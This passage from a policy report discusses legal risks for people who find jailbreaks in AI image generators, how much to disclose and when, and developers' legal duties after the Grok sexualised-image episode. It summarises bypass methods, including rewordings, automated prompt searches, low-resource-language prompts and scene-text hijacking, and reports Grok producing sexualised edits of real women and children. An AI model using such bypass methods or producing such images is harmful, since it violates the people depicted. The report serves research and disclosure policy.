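It is unclear whether ministers have made any regulations yet. Without them, a test that was illegal before June 2026 remains illegal. Once regulations are in place, a tester would still need an authorisation before starting. An independent researcher would probably find it harder to meet strict conditions and pay the fees than a large developer or an established charity would. The two sections don't require testers to report what they find, although a minister could make that a condition.

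Under the scheme, an authorised tester could measure how often the whole system fails, instead of testing each detector separately. This could include pictures on which only one of the two detectors works. The public might still learn little, because the tester would have good reason to withhold the details.

### Tests that use a real person's likeness

Section 112 also lists offences involving adults, so the testing defence could cover them. In England and Wales these include creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult (a fake that appears to be a real intimate picture) and asking someone to create one. Consent is central to these offences, so a tester who uploads a stranger's photograph and asks for a nude version risks prosecution, as well as wronging the person in the photograph.

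A tester can avoid much of this risk by using an invented person, as the Guardian did when it tested chatbots on removing a hijab. But an invented face can't show whether the system recognises and protects a celebrity. An adult volunteer who agrees to the specific test is a better substitute for a celebrity, though the result might still differ for someone famous.

In the US, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime, under certain conditions, to publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without their consent, including an AI-generated one. A tester who makes such a picture and shows it to nobody would not normally break that law, but one who posts it as evidence might. Some states have broader laws.

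British finders may also have to be careful about sharing their methods. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, created an offence of making or supplying something for use in generating purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The definition includes software, services and "information in electronic form". The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that it was made or supplied for that use.

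This offence seems aimed mainly at sellers of "nudify" apps, but the wording could cover a finder who publishes a program that automates a jailbreak, and perhaps one who posts a working prompt. The finder could argue in defence that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent, or that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. The planned testing defence would not help, because section 112 doesn't list this offence, though ministers can add it through further regulations.

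### Employees who report their own company

An employee may know more about a jailbreak than any outside tester, but also risks more by reporting it. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, said the company's lawyers demanded that he delete his open letter about DALL·E 3. If an employee lost their job over a similar report in late 2026, their legal protection would depend on what they reported, whom they told and where they worked.

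The US has no single federal whistleblower law for all private employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud, including fraud against shareholders, to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Microsoft is listed, so Jones might have qualified if he reasonably believed that it was misleading investors about its safeguards. But his complaint was mainly about danger to the public. For example, he wanted Microsoft to change the "E for Everyone" rating of its Android app, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024).

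Senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to address gaps like this. The bill proposed protecting workers who report lawbreaking or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A generator that makes sexual pictures of real people might meet that test, but an employer could argue that the danger is to individuals, not the public.

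California's SB 53, a law specifically for AI companies, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report problems at developers of the most powerful models, but only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. The report must also concern a violation of SB 53 or a danger from a "catastrophic risk", such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A report of an image jailbreak would rarely qualify.

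The state's older general whistleblower law would be more useful. It protects employees who tell a supervisor or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. An employee who reports that a generator produces CSAM has a stronger case than one who reports pictures that are merely offensive. The law might not have helped Jones, who took his complaint to officials in Washington State, because California employment law mostly protects people who work in California.

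The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. An employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns such a breach, so protection for reporting a weak image filter depends on what the law requires of the developer. The employee can report within the company or to an authority. Before going public, they must report to an authority and give it time to act, usually three months, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent danger to the public. Jones posted his open letter 13 days after telling his managers, so under these rules he would have needed an exception.

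Jones's letters to members of Congress and regulators would therefore have had a stronger claim to protection than his LinkedIn post, in both the US and Europe. This puts employees in a difficult position, because Microsoft and OpenAI responded publicly to his claims only after the press became involved.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect good-faith testers through a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue testers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

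Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts. It would offer an appeal to anyone it suspended and restore the accounts of genuine researchers. It would also promise not to restrict research because the results might be against its interests.

In return, testers would report flaws promptly, respect people's privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Both safe harbours would cover every kind of output the company's rules forbid, so an image jailbreak would qualify whether or not it counted as a security vulnerability.

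| Risk | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | No protection | Appeal and reinstatement |
| Lawsuit by the developer | Protected | No protection |
| Lawsuit by somebody else | Developer confirms good faith | No protection |
| Prosecution for computer misuse | Developer treats the access as authorised, but prosecutors decide | No protection |
| Prosecution over the picture itself | No protection | No protection |
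| Retaliation by an employer | No protection | No protection |

More than 150 researchers and other experts supported similar measures in an open letter in March 2024. They included professors from MIT and Stanford and the head of Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE. The signatories asked companies to protect good-faith research from legal action and to have independent reviewers assess researchers' applications for access. The letter appeared about a day before Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and the FTC. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) later made a similar case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

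Longpre and colleagues argue that abusers could not gain protection by pretending to be researchers, because protection would depend on what people did. Someone who made sexual pictures of a classmate and shared them would have broken the law and the disclosure policy, so the promise would not apply. The company could still sue, and the police could still investigate.

This answers the objection well for lawsuits, which take place after the facts are known. It works less well for account bans, because a company has to decide quickly whether to stop someone who repeatedly requests forbidden pictures. Suppose it suspends 10,000 accounts in a month, and 20 belong to genuine testers. If all 20 appeal, and only 1% of the others falsely claim to be researchers, the company will receive about 120 appeals, about 100 of them false. It can't believe everyone who appeals, and by the time it finishes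 its review, a fake nude may already have harmed someone.

The safe-harbour paper acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that universities or non-profit organisations vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and take responsibility for their misuse. This would make impostors easier to exclude, but a company might choose only a few friendly organisations. Vetting would also do little for an artist like Southen, who found a problem by chance. For people outside the scheme, the paper recommends a transparent appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer.

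A safe harbour is also weak if the company decides alone who qualifies. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has a standard safe harbour that instead recommends the two sides settle such disagreements by looking to common security research practice. HackerOne's safe harbour excludes research done for extortion, so a tester who demanded money to keep a jailbreak secret would lose protection.

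Developers have been slow to adopt safe harbours. In 2024, some developers' bug bounties included them, but they mostly covered conventional security problems. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It was still unclear which activities this covered, and the word "academic" might exclude journalists or hobbyists. As of February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

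In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which companies can adopt instead of writing their own. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's existing safe harbour for security research. It is unclear whether any major image company has adopted it. Using HackerOne for a bounty doesn't guarantee that a company's testers are protected, because the older safe harbour covers security research and may not protect someone who reports only a forbidden picture.

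## How much should a finder publish, and when?

Unlike software patches, most repairs to an image generator stop some versions of a jailbreak and leave others usable, so the finder can seldom be sure when it is safe to publish the details. They have to decide which details would help people now and which would mainly help abusers.

### How long a repair lasts

If a finder reports a wording that makes the party-invitation product draw a clown, the company has four main options. The rankings below are approximate because developers rarely publish how long a repair took or what it cost.

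| Repair | Speed | What it covers | Main cost | How the gap can reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported wording | Fastest | That prompt and perhaps close copies | Very little | Somebody changes a few words |
| Tighten a classifier's threshold | Fast | Every request or picture the classifier scores | More wrongful refusals | A new prompt scores below the threshold, or the company relaxes it after complaints |
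| Retrain a classifier | Slower | A family of similar requests or pictures | Collecting examples and testing the result | A variation differs too much from the examples |
| Retrain the image model | Slowest | Potentially every route to the forbidden picture | Computing power and possible damage to acceptable pictures | The next model learns the behaviour again |

Villa and colleagues recommend keeping a list of recently refused requests and checking it before running any other filter, which blocks known prompts with little computation. Entries expire after a set time, so a mistaken refusal isn't permanent. A company could add reported jailbreaks to such a list, but this would block only exact copies.

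Tightening a threshold can have a much larger effect. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained an automated attack on an open image model whose output check used a permissive threshold of 0.85 for sexual content. According to their automated judge, 13.0% of the pictures broke the rules. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05 and left the image model unchanged, the same attack produced no violations. They did not measure how many acceptable pictures the stricter threshold would have blocked, and their method, RISE, still got some forbidden pictures past it.

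Some weaknesses have both a quick repair and a more lasting one. Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3's safeguards were weaker in some languages with little training text. Prompts in one such language produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as the English versions. A relatively easy fix would have been for OpenAI to translate every prompt into English before checking it. The researchers thought training on more representative text was the better long-term solution.

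A repair can also conflict with something customers want. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in which words that a user wants printed in a picture also influence the rest of the scene. A language model that rewrites risky prompts may leave those words unchanged because the user asked for that exact text. The researchers reduced the problem in an open model, FLUX-2-dev, by weakening the words' influence on the rest of the picture early in generation, and the model could still print the text fairly accurately. This takes less computation than retraining, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers call it preliminary.

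A new version of an image generator may accept prompts that an older one refused. Villa and colleagues sent 84 adversarial prompts to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. DALL·E 2 refused 26 of them. DALL·E 3 accepted eight of those 26 and refused 11 that DALL·E 2 had accepted. An accepted prompt doesn't always produce a forbidden picture, and some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer that repairs one version needs to test the next. Villa and colleagues suggest building guardrails as separate modules that can run on every version at once.

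An update can also close a gap. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's text models. The researchers had advised Anthropic that the easiest way to prevent the current version of the attack was to stop users from switching off the models' reasoning. Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5, no longer let users do so. The researchers would like to think their report played a part, but they don't know whether it did.

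### What each part of a disclosure gives away

Finders can publish some details and withhold others.

| Detail | Who gains | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Customers and possible victims, who learn of the risk | People who now know which product to probe |
| Its type | Other developers, who can check their own products | Skilled attackers, or anybody if the method is simple |
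| Success rates | Customers and regulators comparing products | People looking for the weakest product |
| Code | Developers testing repairs, and researchers reproducing results | Anyone able to run it and pay for many attempts |
| Working prompts | The affected developer, and researchers checking the claim | Anyone with an account |
| Pictures | Reviewers checking whether the judge was right | Harassers, if the pictures show real people |

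A finder can more safely publish the type of flaw when it takes skill to turn it into a working prompt. The rewordings that Mustafa and colleagues tested require no technical knowledge, so clearly describing one almost amounts to explaining how to do it. A finder can instead describe the safeguard that failed, for example by saying that the prompt filter misjudged the context of a request. Other developers would then know what to test, though they would have to find examples themselves.

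Publishing success rates can direct abusers to a particular company, even though the figures seem harmless. White Circle reported that Leonardo.ai's safeguards were much easier to get past than its competitors'. But customers also need that information, and withholding it would protect the company from criticism as well as from abuse.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published only some of its results from jailbreak tests on text models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives an overall grade for each of eight models and results for each type of harm, combined across models. The consortium withheld each model's results on each type of harm because it couldn't yet give margins of error that included the automated judge's mistakes. Child-safety experts had advised that such results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations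 that respond to it, so the consortium expects to publish them once it can measure the error.

By that standard, White Circle published some of its figures too early, such as its hate results for GPT-Image-2, which relied on one person's labels.

Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They considered, among other things, how severe that harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials. The worst outcome of publishing a working image prompt is usually far less severe than that of publishing instructions for a weapon. But the prompt gives attackers almost everything they need, since they can use it with just an account, while building a weapon also requires materials.

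Publishing a benchmark's prompts can also make it less useful as a test. If a developer trains its filters on those prompts, its score will improve even if the filters are no better at stopping new ones. A finder who wants to check a repair therefore has a reason to withhold some prompts from the developer as well as the public, at least for a while.

Pictures are the easiest detail to leave out. Most readers can understand a finding from a written description and a count. A reviewer who doubts how the pictures were judged can examine them privately, provided they are legal to possess. Blurring protects readers from a distressing sight, but a real person may still be recognisable from the unblurred parts or the caption.

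### What researchers disclose in practice

Practice varies considerably across six papers on image jailbreaks from 2025 and 2026. Four are the studies by Villa, Kharlapenko, Mustafa, Li and their colleagues. The other two are *PAST2HARM*, in which Mukhopadhyay (2026) tested an adaptive rewording method on Google, OpenAI and Stability AI models, and *JANUS* (2026), which presents an automated search for prompts.

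| Paper | Developers told before publication? | Time before publication | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villa and colleagues | OpenAI, on 19 October 2024 | About ten months before the conference | Code and data | Harmful prompts, available in encrypted form on request |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | "Affected vendors", unnamed | Not given | Software and some judging criteria, both promised on publication | Strategies, prompts, unsafe pictures and the criteria for hate and suicide |
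| Li and colleagues | OpenAI and Google, on 24 August 2026 | Five to ten weeks | Method, measurements and censored pictures | Harmful prompts and those specific to one provider |
| Mukhopadhyay | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI | Not given | Code, jailbreak material and partly censored pictures | Full dataset, except for vetted researchers |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Not mentioned | Not given | Types of rewording, success rates, examples and censored pictures | Exhaustive prompt lists and automated tools |
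| *JANUS* | Not mentioned in its ethics statement | Not given | Method and a gallery of results | Specific attack details |

In four of the six papers, the researchers say they told at least one developer, but only two papers give a date. Researchers who don't mention notifying a developer may still have done so. Villa and colleagues' report of 19 October concerned a vulnerability in the DALL·E 3 interface, which OpenAI acknowledged three days later. They also sent OpenAI the paper before publication but don't say when, so OpenAI may have had much less than ten months to respond to the jailbreaks. Li and colleagues had received no substantive reply from either company by 15 September, 22 days after their report.

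Restricting access to a dataset works only if the public release leaves out the restricted material. Mukhopadhyay limits the full dataset to vetted researchers, yet the paper's abstract links to code, "jailbreak artifacts" and benchmark data. The public collection may be only part of the dataset, but a developer would need to inspect it to know what attackers already have.

Some researchers don't notify developers because the type of flaw is already known. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of text models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives this reason. The argument is weak because a company may know about a type of jailbreak without knowing that it works on its latest product. A private message would also take the finder little effort.

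Withholding details makes published results harder to check. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to check *JANUS*, its code and starting prompts were not public, so they built their own version. It succeeded on some weaker systems but failed on DALL·E 3, where *JANUS* had reported success. Without the missing material, outsiders can't tell whether the rebuilt version was faulty, OpenAI had blocked the method, or the original judge had counted acceptable pictures as violations.

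Controlled access can reduce this problem. For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of text models, the researchers prepared a public set with the dangerous details removed and a restricted set for reviewers and affected companies. They also offered a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint fixed in advance, so that a reviewer who later receives the restricted files can confirm that nobody has altered them. The fingerprint can't show that the original judgements were right, so somebody independent still has to examine the files.

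### Early publication or long silence

People who favour publishing everything early argue that companies act only under pressure. The researcher Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI testing organisation FAR.AI, give this view some support in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They report that Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence in October 2025 that its text model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. They suspect that fear of lawsuits encourages this silence, because a record that a company knew about a danger could help somebody prove negligence.

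Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe how Anthropic opened a channel for reports of cyberattack-related jailbreaks after the US government reportedly caused access to Claude Fable 5 to be suspended. Anyone can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with the company's much more restrictive programme for biological and chemical risks, and attribute the difference to outside pressure.

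These cases support telling the public that a problem exists more than they support publishing working prompts. The pressure on Anthropic came from a government. OpenAI announced new safeguards in June 2026 after the BBC contacted it, although the BBC withheld Mindgard's prompt. Publishing the prompt might have produced a faster response, but it would have let many more people make the pictures in the meantime.

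A better argument for publishing technical details early is that some weaknesses arise from a common design. *OTTER* (2026), a study of prompts that evade toxicity filters, was disclosed to OpenAI before the paper was submitted. It argues that a weakness in the basic design should be described publicly so that other people can work on the whole class of problem. Developers who never received the report could benefit too. This is a good reason to publish the type of flaw, but it doesn't require publishing the prompts that worked.

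The opposing view is that finders should withhold details for a long time, perhaps permanently, because a fix may not remove the flaw everywhere. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a strategy discovered on one image generator could serve as the starting point for a search on another. Maple and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally patch every copy of a downloadable image model, so the details may remain useful to attackers after the developer releases a safer version.

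If a finder never publishes, however, outsiders can't tell whether the developer did anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological and chemical risk bug bounties, which require participants to sign NDAs covering their findings. Anthropic's NDA covers even resolved jailbreaks unless the company agrees to publication. It is also unclear whether participants may warn other companies. The NDAs are meant to prevent leaks, but they may lead a finder who dislikes the terms to post the jailbreak on social media.

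Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly developers can usefully repair a flaw. Google has described fixing jailbreaks as long-term work involving several disciplines. If so, an embargo that lasts until the flaw is gone may never end. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who favour a time-limited embargo, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. If they are right, a few months should often be enough. Mindgard's experience with ChatGPT suggests that developers of image generators can respond within weeks but may overestimate how many variations of a jailbreak they have stopped.

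Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that nondisclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. The finder could then reveal that a company had ignored a report, without showing its customers how to exploit the flaw.

### A shared flaw and a 90-day embargo

The choice is harder when several companies' products share a flaw, as with the rewordings that Mustafa and colleagues tested. Publishing after the first repair exposes the other companies' products, but waiting for all of them delays publication until the slowest company has finished its repair.

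Suppose a finder has 40 prompts that make three companies' invitation products draw clowns. On day 0, the finder tells all three companies about the flaw and announces that a general description of it will be published on day 90. The finder gives each company the same 20 prompts and keeps the other 20 to test whether a fix works beyond the examples supplied.

On day 5, Company A blocks the 20 prompts it received. The finder tries the 20 retained prompts several times each, and 18 still work. Company A then retrains its filter, and by day 45 only 3 still work. This is real progress, but 20 prompts are a small test. If they were a random sample of similar prompts, the share of all such prompts that still worked could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

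Company B replaces its model on day 60 and assumes that this fixed the problem. The finder discovers that 11 of the retained prompts work on the new model and tells the company. Company C has sent only an automated reply, so the finder has asked CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordinator, to contact it.

On day 90, the finder can publish the general type of flaw, the companies' responses, and the number of retained prompts that worked before and after each repair. Company A then gets credit for its progress, Company B's customers learn that the new model is still vulnerable, and Company C can't prevent publication by ignoring the report. Publishing all 40 prompts would expose Company C immediately and give people working methods for the other two products. Publishing nothing would leave Company C's customers unaware of the flaw and remove much of the pressure on the company to respond.

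Ninety days is too long to keep quiet if people are already using the flaw to make sexual pictures of real people. Project Zero allows only seven days for software weaknesses already under attack. A finder could warn the public within days and still withhold the method. A warning may help potential victims recognise a fake and report it sooner.

The finder can reconsider later whether to publish the withheld material. Old prompts may become safe to release fairly quickly, since Kharlapenko and colleagues found that none of the DREAM prompts they tried worked on GPT-Image-2. A strategy for writing new prompts is likely to stay dangerous for longer, because people can adapt it to the next model. Before releasing either, the finder should test it on current products, including those of companies that weren't affected at first. Downloadable models need separate consideration, because people may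 keep using old copies for years after the developer withdraws them.

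## What does the law require of developers?

Laws on harmful AI pictures deal mainly with the people who make or share them and the platforms that host them. A legal disclosure system would also need to require developers to accept outside reports, fix known bypasses, warn other companies that share the flaw and tell the public. As of December 2026, no law in the EU, the UK or the US clearly imposes all four duties on a company that runs an image generator online. These laws cover illegal or dangerous results, not breaches of a company's own rules, so they would not require the party-invitation company to act on the clown pictures.

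The EU has the strictest rules. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned generators that lack adequate safeguards against making sexual pictures of real people. Negotiators agreed on the ban after a worldwide outcry over Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*.

### What Grok allowed

Grok has its own account on X, the social network owned by the same group of companies. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million pictures posted by Grok over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised pictures of women (*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026).

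The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, reached a higher figure. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of the 4.6 million is about 3 million pictures, and CCDH estimated that 23,000 of them showed children.

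With such a large sample, chance could shift the 3 million total by only about 30,000 either way. The figure of 23,000 for children is less certain because it implies only about 100 pictures in the sample. With chance error, it could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Sorting mistakes could matter more than chance, since CCDH used AI to help classify the pictures. Its category also covers sexualised pictures in general, so 3 million is not a count of real people undressed without their consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 pictures of children as CSAM, but some may not meet a particular country's legal definition.

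### A missing guardrail, then partial ones

The company restricted Grok in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | X limited image replies from the Grok account to paying users | Subscribers could still undress people, and others could use X's editing button or the Grok app |
| 14 January | X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | The separate Grok app reportedly still did so |
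| By 19 March | The company limited Grok Imagine to subscribers on its website and app | Subscribers kept access |

The paywall reduced the number of users and gave the company subscribers' payment details, but Futurism points out that subscribers could still make the same requests. Until 14 January, X's problem was mostly a missing guardrail, since plain requests worked.

After that date, anyone who reworded a request to get past X's new check was jailbreaking it. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says that the app reportedly still undressed real people. If plain requests were enough, the company had left one of its products without the guardrail. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such pictures were still on Grok's platform. This shows a failure to remove them,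 but not whether users made them before or after the restrictions. Mindgard's July report on Grok concerned a prompt that never explicitly asked for sexual content.

A better reporting channel would probably have changed little in January, because anyone on X could see the flaw. Similar cases had surfaced as early as May 2025. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year, and argues that the company's guardrails were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If so, the company had the information it needed but lacked the staff or the will to act on it.

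### What regulators and courts did

Governments that blocked Grok got the quickest response. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked it in mid-January and restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia lifted its block after X announced new safeguards, and the Philippines did so after the company promised to remove certain tools. Reporters could still use Grok to undress people in images in late January, so the blocks are better evidence that pressure gets a company to promise changes than that it gets the problem completely fixed.

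Investigations have taken much longer. The European Commission opened one in January, and it was still pending on 3 December. It falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or related closely enough that X should have included it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing a generator by treating it as a separate service.

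Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its own investigation on 12 January, and it is unclear whether it has reached a decision. Ofcom's October warning to X was mainly about hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February. Canada's privacy commissioner finished an investigation, concluding in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

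In the US, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX on 23 November over sexualized images (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when designing and launching Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). If the states win, developers could be liable under ordinary consumer law for missing guardrails.

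Individual victims have also gone to court. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, wants the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). xAI has itself sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM, its first lawsuit against a user (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The lawsuits place responsibility on different parties, but a court could hold both the user and the developer liable.

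### The EU ban on undressing tools

The ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. It covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

A developer breaks the ban by selling a generator intended for such pictures. The developer of a general-purpose generator can break it too, if people can foreseeably and repeatably get such pictures without significant technical changes and the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the pictures and "correct observed or reported misuse". According to the regulation's introductory text, misuse includes getting around the safeguards, so the term covers jailbreaks.

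A finder, testing with a volunteer's permission, might discover a rewording that makes a generator undress people in photographs, and report it to the developer. If the developer ignores the report and the method keeps working, the developer may be selling a prohibited product. This gives developers a stronger legal reason to act on image jailbreak reports than they have had before. But the regulation sets no deadline for the fix and doesn't require the developer to reply to the finder. Its introductory text lists "notice and action mechanisms" only as one safeguard a company could use.

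The ban doesn't cover partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity, so many of the bikini edits of adults made on X would still be allowed. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks that produce gore, hateful content, or nude pictures of invented adults.

It is hard to predict how often a safeguard can fail and still count as reliable. If a bypass works on 3% of prompts, the developer could argue that the safeguard has reduced the risk enough, but a regulator could answer that a user only has to keep trying. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

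The Commission's AI Office enforces the ban when the same company develops both the model and the product, or when the generator is part of a very large platform such as X. National authorities handle most other cases, such as a design tool built on another company's model. The AI Office can act on a complaint, order a company to give it access to a system, and inspect the company's premises. It must publish its decisions against companies, which gives the public some information that developers don't have to release.

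Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. Before the ban took effect, one national regulator told the outlet that the EU had not fully settled how enforcement would work.

### Incident reporting under the AI Act

Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the AI Act as an example of governments starting to require incident reports. The article requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. But it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, which don't normally include general image generators. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*,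 a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Article 73 will therefore have little effect until those dates, and hardly any effect on image generators even after that.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, which can include image models, have applied since August 2025. Developers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can do and where they fall short. This requirement could help a deployer such as Adobe, but it doesn't oblige a developer to warn a competitor.

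Developers of the most powerful models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A single forbidden picture would rarely count as a serious incident, but a large number of fake nudes might, because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

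A code of practice gives more detail on these duties. It lists user feedback, reporting channels and bug bounties among the ways a developer can monitor a model after release. OpenAI and Google have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, and a company can follow the code without offering a bounty for image jailbreaks.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers image generators

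The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products, comes closest to making coordinated disclosure compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users.

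From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will need a contact address for reports and a coordinated disclosure policy. They will have to fix vulnerabilities promptly and publish information about them once a fix is out. If they find a vulnerability in a component from another company, they must tell that company.

These rules may not help someone who finds an image jailbreak. The Act covers products placed on the market and any remote processing they need to function, so it generally does not cover a generator that people use only through a website. It is more likely to cover a phone app that sends prompts to the developer's servers.

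Even then, the jailbreak would have to count as a vulnerability, which the Act defines as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include actions that harm other people, so a finder could argue that making a fake nude qualifies. The developer could reply that the app's security is intact. This same dispute keeps jailbreaks out of most bug bounties, and it could also keep them out of the EU's disclosure rules.

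### Laws in the UK and the US

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content, to search engines and to pornography sites. Since March 2025, services that host users' content have had to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps against it and remove it quickly once they know about it. They must also let people report it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

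X has to follow these rules, but the Act as passed in 2023 doesn't cover a generator that returns a picture only to the person who requested it. Ministers promised in February 2026 to extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, but it is unclear how much of that change is in force. Under the existing duties, a person can report an illegal picture, but the company doesn't have to accept a report about the method that produced it.

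In the US, the Take It Down Act has a similar gap. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove a non-consensual intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. If ten people use the same jailbreak to make ten different fakes of one woman, she may have to request the removal of each, and the generator can still produce more.

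California's SB 53 protects some AI whistleblowers and requires the developers it covers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Members of the public can report them too. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws concern catastrophic risks, so they would rarely cover an image jailbreak. California's AB 621 targets companies that keep supplying a deepfake pornography service after receiving evidence of what it does. It could affect a developer whose API a customer uses to build such a service, but it doesn't create a general duty to fix jailbreaks.

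### Should disclosure be mandatory?

People harmed by a jailbreak have no say in how a developer handles reports of it, and under voluntary programmes other companies with the same flaw may never learn of it. Outsiders can't always investigate for themselves. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked a study of such images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. A legal duty could guarantee a reply to people who report a flaw and ensure that other affected companies hear about it.

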